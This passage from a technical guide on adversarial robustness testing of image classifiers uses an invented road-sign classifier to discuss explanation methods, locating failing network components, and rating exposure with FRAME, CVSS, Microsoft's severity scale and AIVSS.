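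On 50 photographs of flowers, the method altered far fewer pixels than two established methods and kept closer to the edges of objects, as its penalty requires. All these searches started with inputs that the classifier got wrong and looked for a change that would correct the classification. For a vulnerability report, testers would instead start with inputs it classifies correctly and look for changes that cause errors.

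For images, after the search, the method undoes changes of up to 10 brightness levels out of 255, because people would hardly notice them, as long as the classifier still gives the target answer. But the attacker in the road-sign test may change each value by at most 8, so the method tends to remove the kind of change that attacker makes. A readable counterfactual can show which visible differences separate "stop" from "speed limit" for the classifier, but it may not explain how the invisible attack worked.

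Kuriabov and colleagues also use the search to find out which wrong answers are within reach. For each input, they define a tolerance region, which contains every altered input whose cost stays below a limit τ. The cost is the sparsity penalty plus the size of the change. They then search for each class separately and enter the results in a tolerance-region confusion matrix:

C_ij = share of inputs of class i from which the search reaches class j within τ

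One input can count in several columns, so the rows need not add up to 100%. Testers could do the same on the invented road-sign classifier, with the pixel budget of 8/255 as the limit. They might be able to make the classifier label 116 of the 200 stop signs as "speed limit", 52 as "no entry" and 31 as "yield". The ordinary matrix under attack had only 104 stop signs in the "speed limit" column, because it recorded one wrong answer per picture.

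Kuriabov and colleagues compared four classifiers of handwritten digits on 100 pictures. Their vulnerability score is the average number of wrong classes within reach of a picture, divided by ten. Each picture has nine wrong classes, so the maximum score is 0.9.

| Classifier | τ = 120 | τ = 350 | τ = 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| Decision tree | 0.045 | 0.073 | 0.098 |
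| Logistic regression | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.278 |
| Neural network | 0.280 | 0.737 | 0.900 |

The neural network was the most accurate on unaltered pictures but the least robust by this measure. At the largest limit, the search could turn almost any digit into any other.

However, the comparison favours the other three classifiers over the neural network. The search needs gradients, so the researchers ran it directly on the neural network but used smooth imitations of the others. They counted a success only if the altered picture also fooled the original classifier. Some of the random forest's apparent robustness may come from a poor imitation, much as ZOO made tree models look invulnerable on the phishing data. Logistic regression has usable gradients, so it did not need an imitation.

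The diagonal of the matrix counts the pictures from which the correct class is reachable. Kuriabov and colleagues describe its average as robust accuracy, but this average rises as the limit grows, whereas robust accuracy falls.

### Translating the change into concepts

Even a compact patch of altered pixels may mean little to a buyer. Concept-based methods describe the change in terms people recognise. Suppose the testers can score how strongly the road-sign classifier detects a concept in a picture. After an attack on a stop sign, "white lettering" stays at 0.9 and "octagonal shape" falls from 0.8 to 0.7, but "round red border" rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The testers might suspect that the attack imitates the border of a speed limit sign. To check, they would raise only that concept inside the classifier and see whether the answer changes.

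In an early study, *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) examined five image networks and eight classes, including fire trucks, zebras and bananas. They made 42,000 attacked pictures with three gradient attacks and another 400 with a visible patch. For each picture, they recorded the values in a late layer of the network and subtracted those for the unaltered original. They then broke the differences down into a few recurring directions and moved the original's values along one direction at a time.

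Pushing along one or two directions was often enough to change the answer to the attacker's target, although the push had to be larger than the full change. Attacks aimed at the same class used similar directions even when they started from different classes, so an attack that gets a zebra classified as a taxi resembles one that gets an orange classified as a taxi. This suggests grouping failures in a report by the wrong answer as well as by the correct class.

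Naming the directions was harder, and people had to do it because the software only finds recurring patterns. In attacks on images of fire trucks, the researchers could follow a "windshield" concept as its highlighted area moved, but one attack also produced a new concept that they could not interpret. The study covered only older network designs and attacks aimed at a chosen class, so its results may not apply to every classifier.

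ConceptLens works in the opposite direction, starting with words. In *What's Pulling the Strings?*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a picture and a sentence to ALBEF, a separate model trained on 14.1 million pictures to match images with text. For an aeroplane, the sentence might mention its wings, its body and the sky. They measure how well the picture matches the whole sentence, how confidently ALBEF predicts each word when it is hidden, and which parts of the picture ALBEF associates with that word. A difference in these measurements between the original and attacked pictures is a concept shift.

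When an attack made a classifier mistake aeroplanes for birds, Chang and colleagues used another model, ALBEF, to measure the change in the picture. ALBEF's confidence in the word "airplane" shifted only slightly, while its confidence in "body" and "sky" shifted more. These measurements show only how ALBEF responds to the altered picture, so the paper's conclusion that the classifier relies heavily on those two concepts doesn't follow. Testers could check the idea about the sky by replacing the sky in unaltered pictures and counting how often the classifier's answer changes.

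The attack in that example also used a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one for small pictures. Chang and colleagues found that subtler attacks were harder to detect. Their detector, which uses the same measurements, caught every picture from the single-step attack at 8/255, but only 66% and 52.5% of those from two attacks that look for the smallest change that will fool the classifier. They acknowledge that a small change can fool a classifier without much effect on what the picture means. Such an attack may not alter any everyday concept that a report could describe.

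### Why a heat map can mislead

A heat map can highlight the object and miss the cause of the error. On an attacked stop sign, a map for "speed limit" will probably highlight the sign, because covering it removes the evidence for every class of sign. The map might look the same if the decisive changes were in the sky, so lay readers may well mistake the bright area for the cause. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, the attack failed on far more cat images once the researchers had painted the background white. A heat map highlighting a cat's face would not have suggested that the background mattered.

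Attributions can also change when the prediction barely does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, summarises work by Ghorbani, Dombrowski and their colleagues on common gradient-based maps, including Grad-CAM. They made tiny changes to an image that substantially altered the map but left the prediction almost unchanged. A different map after an attack therefore does not prove that the attack used the highlighted region.

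The developer of a model can manipulate explanations too. Slack and colleagues, whom the survey also cites, trained a model that discriminated on real data but produced harmless-looking explanations under SHAP and a similar method, LIME. Both methods query the model with artificial inputs, on which it behaved differently. A buyer therefore has reason to be wary of maps that come only from the seller.

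*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) proves a guarantee for classifiers that take a vote over many random subsets of an input's features. If an attacker changes the answer by altering at most T features, a minimum number of the altered features will appear among those the method ranks as most important. This minimum is calculated for each input and value of T. The guarantee does not extend to an ordinary classifier that processes the whole image at once.

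The hardest problem is that the attack may exploit something for which people have no word. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct class. For two classes, with y equal to +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robust if this still holds after the attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each input:

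average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature is useful to the classifier on ordinary pictures, but it fails this second test because an attacker can reverse its meaning with a small change.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that such features exist by slightly altering CIFAR-10 training pictures so that an ordinary classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen class. They then labelled each picture with that class. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new classifier trained on them got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second version, each class always received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The invisible changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

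Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model while the model relies on such features. If they are right, readers should be a little suspicious of a clear explanation of a failure unless the testers have checked it by experiment.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later found that these features are useful to models with the same kind of training objective, but not to models with a different kind. For example, features useful to a model that learns from labels are not useful to one that learns by comparing unlabelled pictures. This weakens the idea that the features are properties of the data alone, but a classifier can still depend on them.

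Another explanation is that an attack changes many unrelated features slightly. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by representing them with overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Because of this overlap, changing one feature disturbs others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this is why attacks look like noise. In small artificial models, they found that more overlap made attacks more effective and that adversarial training reduced the overlap. For a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training and had to infer the overlap.

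In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that changed a classifier's answer from "truck" to "car" but also weakened the evidence for "horse" and strengthened it for "ship". They predicted such side effects from the overlap between classes in the network's last layer. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when they forced the ten CIFAR-10 classes through two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. They present superposition as one sufficient cause of vulnerability, not a necessary one. Where it is the cause, no single region or concept accounts for the failure, and whoever writes the vulnerability report should state this instead of naming the brightest patch.

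### Turning a heat map into a claim that can fail

Suppose the testers of the road-sign classifier compare maps for attacked and unattacked stop signs and find the largest differences in a strip along the sign's edge. A typical caption would be "The model was confused by the edge of the sign". No experiment could prove this wrong, because it contains no prediction of what would happen if the edge were different.

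A better version of the claim is that an attacker who changes only the edge strip, by at most 8/255 per colour value, causes more errors than one who changes an equally large area elsewhere. The testers pick the strip using one half of the stop signs and test the claim on the other half, for the same reason they split the pictures before naming a worst class. In the invented example, the second half contains 96 signs that the classifier reads correctly without an attack.

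| What the attacker may change | Errors among 96 stop signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 61 | 64% |
| Edge strip only | 43 | 45% |
| Same area within the lettering | 15 | 16% |
| Same area in random patches | 13 | 14% |

The random patches are a necessary comparison because an attacker will cause some errors whichever part of a picture they change. If changing the edge strip had caused no more errors than changing random patches, the testers should have dropped the heat map from the report.

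They can also run the test in reverse by taking the 61 pictures on which the full attack succeeded and restoring the original pixels in one region. Restoring the edge strip brings back the correct answer in 40 of them. In the other 21, the changes outside the strip are enough to cause the error. Restoring the lettering brings back the correct answer in nine of the 61.

The report can print the map with a caption that gives the 45%, the 16% and the number of signs. The developer can retrain the classifier with attacks on the edge strip and rerun the tests in all four rows of the table. If the second row improves and the first does not, the attack is working through another part of the picture. Stickers on the edge of a real sign would need a separate test, because they change fewer pixels, but change each by much more than 8/255.

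## Finding which internal components fail

The edge-strip test shows the developer of the invented road-sign classifier where in the picture the attack has most of its effect. To repair the network, the developer also has to find which of its parts turn small pixel changes into a wrong answer.

A neural network calculates its answer in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before it into new ones, called activations. In an image network, most layers slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture. Each kernel produces its own map of activations, called a channel, which might be strong wherever there is a diagonal edge. Some researchers call a channel a neuron, although in simpler layers a neuron is a single number. Blaming one of these components for a failure means claiming that the attack would have succeeded less often if the component had behaved normally.

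### Measuring a change and testing its effect

How much a channel contributes to a wrong classification depends on how much its activations change under attack and how much weight later layers give it. The easiest way to rank components is to compare their activations on clean and attacked images, but this measures only the change. It can rank a channel that has little effect on the classification above one that changes less but contributes far more to the error.

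Intervening on the network gives better evidence. Testers record every activation for a clean picture and for its attacked version. They then rerun the clean picture with one channel's values replaced by the attacked ones, and check whether the answer changes. They also do the reverse, rerunning the attacked picture with one channel's clean values restored.

Suppose the first layer of the road-sign classifier has 16 channels. The testers use half of the stop signs to pick two channels, then test those channels on the 96 signs in the other half. The full attack makes the classifier misclassify 61 of those 96 signs.

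| Channel | Average change under attack | Errors after swapping in attacked values, of 96 | Correct answers regained by restoring clean values, of 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 3 | 40% | 2 | 1 |
| Channel 9 | 12% | 21 | 17 |
| Average of the other 14 | 15% | 3 | 2 |

A ranking by size of change would have sent the developer to channel 3, which hardly matters.

Testers can also remove a channel by setting it to zero. This doesn't require a clean copy of the picture, but a channel full of zeros may be unusual for the network. Swapping has a milder version of this problem, because the mixture of clean and attacked channels may not occur with any real picture. An attacker can only change pixels, so the 21 errors measure the channel's influence, not an attack success rate.

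### InterpretGAN's figures for each layer

In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) introduced InterpretGAN, an early attempt to work out how much each layer contributed to a classifier's failure. For each layer, they trained a generator to turn the activations into a realistic picture that kept the information the classifier used. When they attacked an image of a "0", the pictures from successive layers gradually came to look like a "6".

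They then gave the generated pictures back to the classifier and charged each layer with the loss of accuracy since the previous one:

vulnerability of layer i = Accᵢ₋₁ − Accᵢ, with Acc₀ = 100%

The table shows their results for two classifiers of handwritten digits, under an iterative attack with a budget of 0.3.

| Layer | Ordinary model: accuracy | Ordinary model: vulnerability | Hardened model: accuracy | Hardened model: vulnerability |
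|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 52.6% | 47.4% | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| Convolutional 2 | 26.3% | 26.3% | 94.0% | 1.1% |
| Convolutional 3 | 21.6% | 4.7% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional 4 | 9.9% | 11.7% | 92.6% | 1.3% |
| Fully connected 1 | 4.3% | 5.6% | 90.1% | 2.5% |
| Fully connected 2 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 90.0% | 0.1% |
| Fully connected 3 | 3.5% | −0.5% | 89.5% | 0.5% |

The second and fourth layers include max pooling, which keeps only the largest of every four activations. Zheng and colleagues found that the attack changed which activation was largest in 40.9% of cases at the first pooling step and 18.1% at the second. When they replaced the maximum with an average and retrained the hardened model, its accuracy under a longer version of the attack rose from 82.0% to 87.5%. On CIFAR-10, the same replacement gained 0.9 to 2.3 points. These gains came from changing the suspected component,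 but they are modest and apply only to gradient attacks.

The 47.4% figure for the first layer is harder to trust. The researchers compressed that layer's activations with another network, which had three convolutional layers and pooling, before feeding them to the generator. The attack may have misled this extra network, in which case some of the measured damage came from it rather than from the first layer.

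### Swapping channels in the first layer

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, criticise earlier rankings of neurons for measuring only sensitivity. Their method, Adversarial Intervention, swaps attacked values into chosen channels of a clean picture:

h_mixed = m · h_clean + (1 − m) · h_attacked

Here h is a layer's activations, and m is 0 for the swapped channels and 1 for the rest. They applied this to the first convolutional layer of three undefended networks, using only test pictures the networks classified correctly.

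On CIFAR-10, swapping one of the 16 channels in the first layer of a ResNet-20 lowered accuracy by up to 19%. Swapping three channels had little effect for most of the 560 possible combinations, but the worst lowered accuracy by 98%. The most damaging channels were the same whether the researchers swapped one or three. On Imagenette, a small collection of photographs, swapping four of the 32 channels in an EfficientNetV2 was enough to cut accuracy by more than half. A simple network that distinguished threes from sevens was harder to disrupt, and almost half of its 16 channels had to be swapped.

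Picking the worst of 560 combinations makes its effect look larger than it is, just as picking the worst class does. A 98% drop is far too large to be chance, but testers should confirm the exact ranking of the combinations on new pictures.

The result also depends on the attack. These figures come from Auto-PGD (APGD), an attack in AutoAttack. With Carlini & Wagner and HopSkipJump on the CIFAR-10 network, the researchers had to swap almost all the channels to do similar damage. One likely reason is that both attacks look for the smallest change that fools the network, so less of it reaches any one channel. The ranking of channel combinations by their effect on the class scores was nearly the same for all three attacks, which suggests that a developer could use one attack to find the weak channels and expect them to matter for others.

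Channels with larger kernel weights tended to be more vulnerable. Coppola and Lee suggest that large weights amplify the attacker's noise, but call for tests on more models and data sets. They did not examine deeper layers.

### Neurons in the last convolutional layer

*Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive tool for studying the last convolutional layer, where neurons respond to things people can name, such as wheels. The tool ranks neurons in two ways. The first replaces small patches of the clean picture with patches from the attacked version, maps where this most harms the classification, and looks for neurons that respond to those areas. The second multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight to get its contribution to a class score, then compares its contributions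 to the original class and the wrong one.

In the CIFAR-10 example, a ResNet18 had 512 such neurons. Neuron 476 responded to the wheels of aeroplanes, and neuron 214 to the wheels of cars. When an attack made the network mistake a plane for a car, neuron 476 stopped responding and neuron 214 responded to the plane's wheels.

Neuron 403 is a less convincing case. Its contribution hardly changed when an attack made the network classify a cat as a dog, but the area it responded to moved from the cat's face to its feet. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack misled the neuron. However, the network discards location when it condenses each neuron's map into a single number, before it calculates the class scores. If that number stayed the same, the move from face to feet cannot have contributed to the error. Swapping the neuron's value under attack into the network's run on the clean picture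 would have shown whether the neuron contributed.

Two research scientists who were not co-authors, both with doctorates and experience of adversarial attacks, evaluated the tool in sessions of about 90 minutes each. Both liked it. One wanted to retrain the network with the wheels masked so that it would learn other features of cars. The other suspected that different attacks might produce different rankings and proposed pasting a car's wheels onto a plane to see how the network responded. But the study's researchers guided them through prepared cases, so the sessions do not show that an expert, much less a buyer, could find a fault without help.

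### DeepProv's map of the whole network

Security analysts trace an intrusion through logs of which program opened which file. Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to neural networks in *DeepProv*. For each input, their system records which components were active, how strongly, and how they were connected. The result is a map of how information flowed through the network, which they use for repair:

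1. Build maps for many clean and attacked inputs, and compare how often and how strongly each component is active.
2. Train a second network to tell the two kinds of map apart, and use attribution to find the components and connections on which it relies.
3. Switch off components that are active only under attack, and move others towards their typical value on clean inputs.
4. Keep only the changes that raise accuracy under attack by more than they lower accuracy on clean inputs.

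The network's weights stay the same. In the third step, the best setting replaced the activation entirely with the typical clean value. The table shows results for repairs in several layers, tested with the same attack that guided them.

| Model | Attack | Accuracy under attack, before and after | Accuracy without attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | PGD | 3.5%, 74.6% | 97.7%, 97.0% |
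| CIFAR-10, small network | PGD | 3.3%, 36.3% | 81.5%, 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | PGD | 3.1%, 63.3% | 87.9%, 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | APGD | 4.1%, 26.3% | 87.9%, 85.5% |
| Malware, by behaviour | Added features | 52.6%, 87.9% | 95.4%, 95.0% |
| Malware, by file contents | Added features | 0.1%, 84.3% | 94.9%, 94.6% |

Ben Hmida and colleagues report that repairing a single layer raises accuracy under attack by about 55% on average. Their detailed results show a lower average gain across all 20 combinations of model and attack, about 31 percentage points for repairing the best single layer and about 37 for repairing several layers.

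They also conclude that early layers matter most. But in the digit model, "layer 0" is the list of 784 pixel values, so repairing it cleans up the input image rather than fixing a component. In ResNet18, the best single layer to repair against each of the three gradient attacks was in the middle of the network.

The gains shrink further when the attack changes. The ResNet18 repaired against PGD got 63.3% right under PGD but only 9.1% under SIT, a black-box attack. If a picture counts as right only when the model classifies it correctly under every attack, this model's robust accuracy is at most 9.1%, and none of the six repaired versions of ResNet18 could exceed 12.0%. The repairs to ResNet18 also depend on a separate detector to decide which inputs look attacked. All six attacks on the image models are standard, and an attacker who knew about the detector might get past it. DeepProv may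 still help a developer decide where to look, but these figures do not justify calling the repaired model robust.

### Are overlapping features the underlying cause?

These methods locate the damage without explaining why a network is so easy to disturb. One proposed explanation is superposition, the storing of features in overlapping directions. With such overlap, the strength the network reads for feature j is

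reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over the other features i

Here a is a feature's true strength, v is its direction, and vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap between two directions. Suppose "round red border" has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 40 unrelated features. An ordinary stop sign activates only a few of them, so the error in the reading for "round red border" is small. An attack that raises the strength of all 40 by 0.25 adds 40 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.5 to that reading, although the picture has no such border.

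Gorton and Lewis linked overlap to vulnerability in small models that compressed 100 features into 20 units. They varied the overlap by changing how rare the features were. After adversarial training, the models were often more robust than their remaining overlap would predict, so Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the directions matters as well as the amount of overlap.

To infer the overlap in a full-sized ResNet18, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoder reconstructed the activations of robust models more accurately, which they take as a sign of less overlap. Attacked pictures also activated more features than clean ones, 2.8 times as many in the last stage under PGD. Both results fit the theory, but the evidence is indirect.

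Stevinson and colleagues used small models, simple enough that they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps alone. The attacks that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the model had as many dimensions as classes, the overlap disappeared and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Attacks transferred between models 98% of the time when the training data forced both into the same arrangement, but only 5% of the time when the arrangements were free to differ.

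Their evidence from image classifiers is more limited. They trained networks with progressively stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, which reduced the number of dimensions the networks effectively used from 29 to 6. As this number fell, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects of an attack rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlap therefore seems to affect attacks on heavily compressed networks, but it predicted little about the least compressed one.

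The main counter-evidence comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), who published *Superposition as Lossy Compression* in December 2025. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. To check, they used a sparse autoencoder to count a layer's effective features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), superposition = F / N

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation and N is the number of neurons. Four equally active features count as 4, but if one accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, they count as 2.6. In small models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

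When the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, adversarial training increased the number of effective features while making the network more robust. With harder tasks or smaller networks, the number fell. Bereska and colleagues found this pattern in several network designs, including ResNet-18, and on three image datasets, including CIFAR-10.

This rules out the simple version of the theory, in which a more robust network always has less superposition. It doesn't refute the experiments with small models, because the number of features reveals little about how their directions are arranged. A network might add features and still arrange them so that they interfere less. The ResNet18 that Gorton and Lewis studied was trained on ImageNet, a hard task for a network of that size, so a reduction there is consistent with both sets of results. Superposition is probably one of several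 causes of vulnerability, and nobody has measured how much it contributes in a full-sized classifier.

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training the language model GPT-2 Small with and without attacks. On a task that required choosing the right name to complete a sentence, the model trained with attacks (the robust model) used 26% fewer features than the ordinary one. However, reproducing 70% of the behaviour took more internal connections in the robust model (1,000 against 512). The two models were level at 85%, and at 95% the robust model needed far fewer (2,000 against 16,000). If image classifiers behave similarly, a report that lists only a few features may still have to list many parts to repair.

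### Which findings to report

Component findings belong in an annex for the developer, who can change a pooling step, retrain with a penalty on a weak channel, or monitor that channel in use. An entry for the road-sign classifier could read: "Attacked values in channel 9 of the first layer caused 21 errors on 96 stop signs, compared with an average of 3 for channels not selected for testing. Restoring the channel's clean values corrected 17 of 61 errors." The entry should also identify the attack, the model version and the pictures used to select the channel.

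If the testers have only measured how much a component changes, the annex should list that component as a suspected cause of the failure. Superposition needs an entry only if they have measured it in the classifier itself, and it would still be only a possible explanation for the developer to test.

A buyer can seldom use these channel-level results. Channel 9 has no counterpart in a competitor's model, and a network with one very weak channel is not necessarily easier to attack than one whose weakness is spread over all 16. The buyer needs to know whether the developer has repaired the fault and what the robust accuracy was, overall and for stop signs, when testers attacked the repaired version. The channel results can still matter to a buyer who plans to retrain the network for other signs, because retraining often leaves the early layers largely unchanged, so a weak first-layer channel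 could carry over into the buyer's product.

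## Rating how exposed the classifier is

The invented road-sign classifier gets only 35% of stop signs right under attack. This figure, its robust accuracy, measures how often it is right once an attacker with certain knowledge and access has altered the pictures. To judge how much the weakness matters, a buyer also needs to know who would attack, how they would get that access, what they would gain and what harm an error would cause. The answers differ from one use to another, so the report needs a separate rating for exposure, which is how likely somebody is to exploit the weakness in a particular use and how much harm would follow.

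### One classifier in two uses

Suppose a carmaker uses the classifier in a driver-assistance system for public roads, and a roads authority uses the same version to sort archived photographs that the public sent in.

| | Driver assistance | Photo archive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 62% overall, 35% on stop signs | 62% overall, 35% on stop signs |
| Who might attack | A vandal, an extortionist, someone with a grudge against a driver | A bored contributor |
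| Access to the digital picture | Only after breaking into the car's electronics | Anyone who uploads a file |
| Access to the sign itself | Anyone on the pavement | Of little use |
| Cost of one error | The car may drive through a junction | A photograph lands in the wrong folder |

The attack in the test is much easier to carry out on the archive than on the car, because a contributor can alter a file before uploading it. But contributors have hardly any reason to do so. An error in the car could kill someone, but the attacker must first break into the electronics, and someone who can do that may have simpler ways to cause a crash.

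The more obvious danger to the car is a few stickers on a real sign, which the testers did not try. Stickers can change pixels by far more than the tested budget, but they cover only part of the sign and have to work through a camera, at different distances and in different light. Accuracy on signs with stickers could therefore be higher or lower than 35%. Measuring it requires a separate test in which a car approaches real signs, some with adversarial stickers and others with random stickers of the same size for comparison. Until somebody runs that test, the report should list stickers as unrated.

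### FRAME, a risk score from a questionnaire

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, propose an automated way to rank the attacks that a given system faces. It works in five steps:

1. The system's owner picks one attacker, such as an employee or a customer, and fills in a questionnaire. It covers the system's design, how easily this attacker could do various things, and how bad various outcomes would be. FRAME converts the answers on ease and harm to numbers between 0 and 1.
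2. A fixed table links each type of attack to the conditions it needs, out of a list of 18, and to the harms it causes, out of a list of 11.
3. For each attack, FRAME multiplies the scores of the conditions to get its feasibility, once for digital and once for physical execution, and rescales the results.
4. It estimates the success rate from published papers on similar attacks and systems.
5. It combines feasibility, success rate and impact into a score from 0 to 10 and ranks the attacks.

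The last step uses these formulas:

L = feasibility × success rate, for digital and physical execution separately

L_overall = 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical)

score = 10 × L_overall × impact

Impact rises with the number of harms and their severity. FRAME also sets a score to zero if the attacker lacks something essential, such as full knowledge of the model for a white-box attack.

Owners need to know their system but not the research on attacks. ChatGPT rewrites the general questions to suit the system. For a model that ranks product reviews, a question about "incorrect outputs for specific inputs" becomes one about reviews that trick the model into putting bad reviews at the top. ChatGPT also turns the five highest-ranked attacks into short scenarios. Owners still have to answer some difficult questions, such as how easily an attacker could obtain the training data.

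The rescaling in step 3 makes it hard to compare systems, because the most feasible attack within each mode of execution always gets a 1, however difficult it is. This seems to have affected the published scores. The same attack, repeated trial and error against the model's decisions, scored 7.48 on both an e-mail filter and a model that ranks product photographs. On two other systems it scored 5.984, which is exactly 0.8 × 7.48. The four systems probably had the same likelihood and differed only in their owners' answers about impact.

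Testers can leave out the rescaling and replace the published success rates with their own results. For the two uses of the road-sign classifier, the calculation might look like this:

| | Driver assistance | Photo archive |
|---|---|---|
| Digital attack: feasibility × success rate | 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.032 | 0.80 × 0.64 = 0.512 |
| Stickers: feasibility × success rate | 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.320 | 0 |
| Overall likelihood | 0.342 | 0.512 |
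| Impact | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Score | 3.4 | 0.5 |

The 0.64 is the measured attack success rate on stop signs. The 0.40 for stickers is a guess, and so are the feasibility and impact values. Nearly all of the car's rating comes from the sticker attack, which nobody has tested. Without it, the car's score would fall to 0.3 and the archive would look like the riskier use.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems: the review ranker, the e-mail filter, the photograph ranker, a product-search classifier, a controller for mobile network traffic and one for satellite beams. Developers and researchers who worked on each system answered the questionnaire and later broadly agreed with the top-ranked threats. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning then discussed each case and rated the overall ranking between 8 and 10 out of 10, averaging 9. They also rated each of the top five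 attacks, averaging 9.2 for the accuracy of its score and 8.9 for its relevance.

These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the specialists had read FRAME's output before they judged it. A stronger test would be to have them rank the threats before reading the output, or to run the attacks and see which worked. The success rates are also uncertain, because ChatGPT extracted them from papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8.

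FRAME updates a score incorrectly after a repair. It multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate after adversarial training, so 5.984 becomes 1.795 if the new rate is 30%. But the old score already includes the old success rate. If that was 75%, a repair that had no effect would still lower the score by a quarter. The new rate should replace the old one, which would give a score of about 2.4. FRAME seems most useful as a structured list of questions, with its ranking treated as a first draft for someone to check.

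### Three severity scales

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the non-profit FIRST maintains. Its base score runs from 0 to 10. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, the score depends on how the attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. It also depends on the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in others connected to it.

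None of the answers records how often an attack succeeds, so the base score could stay the same even if a developer raised accuracy on attacked stop signs from 35% to 75%.

A document from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, includes two scored examples that come close to the two uses here. An attack that needs only an ordinary account on a network and slightly damages integrity scores 5.3, which fits the archive. An attack that needs high privileges on a local network and severely damages integrity and availability scores 6.9. This fits the car if the attacker gets in through its internal network and the driver can no longer rely on the assistance system at all. The "Medium" band runs from 4.0 to 6.9, so a misfiled photograph and a missed stop sign would both be rated "Medium". Counting the brakes as a second affected system would probably push the car into "High".

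FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that the base score measures severity and warns against using it alone to assess risk. Users can add threat metrics, which reflect whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, and environmental metrics, which reflect where the system runs. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* explains that the environmental metrics can record danger to people and change the score, but the separate Safety metric in the supplemental group does not affect it. NIST does not assess any of these extra metrics for its national database of software flaws, so a customer who looks up a score there has to add them.

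Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems covers ordinary classifiers. Its example of "input perturbation" is an altered image that a model misclassifies. Microsoft rates the weakness "Critical" if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and "Important" if the user has to click on something. Otherwise the weakness is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately and gives no severity level in the table.

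Read literally, the scale would class the stop-sign weakness as a content-related issue in both uses, because the attacker doesn't steal data or take over an account. The scale suits online services, and a face-recognition login that let in the wrong person could well be "Critical". It also rates similar errors differently depending on their cause. If an attacker had poisoned the training data so that the car misread stop signs, the rating would be "Critical", because the model makes decisions that affect other people.

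OWASP's own scale, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), starts from the CVSS base score. An earlier text, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, focused on language models but also aimed to cover a wide range of AI systems. The current version 0.8, which OWASP released in March 2026, is for agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act through software tools. It adds part of the distance between the base score and 10:

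AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T] × M

F is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tool access, long-term memory and self-modification. Each factor is scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 0.97 if a working demonstration of the attack exists. M is 1 without safeguards and falls to 0.67 with strong ones.

Most of the factors are zero for a road-sign classifier because it has no tools, memory or conversations. For the classifier in the car, an assessor might give 1 each for autonomy, use of sensors and lack of insight into decisions, so F is 3 and the score is 7.8. For the one in the archive, the assessor might give 0.5 for autonomy and 1 for lack of insight, so the score is 6.0.

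| Scale | What it scores | Fit with an ordinary classifier | Stop signs, car | Stop signs, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0, base score | Technical severity of a flaw | Partial; ignores how often attacks succeed | 6.9, Medium | 5.3, Medium |
| Microsoft | Harm to users' data and accounts | Covers image classifiers, but not physical harm | Content-related issue | Content-related issue |
| AIVSS 0.8 | CVSS plus the capabilities of an agent | Poor; most factors do not apply | 7.8, High | 6.0, Medium |

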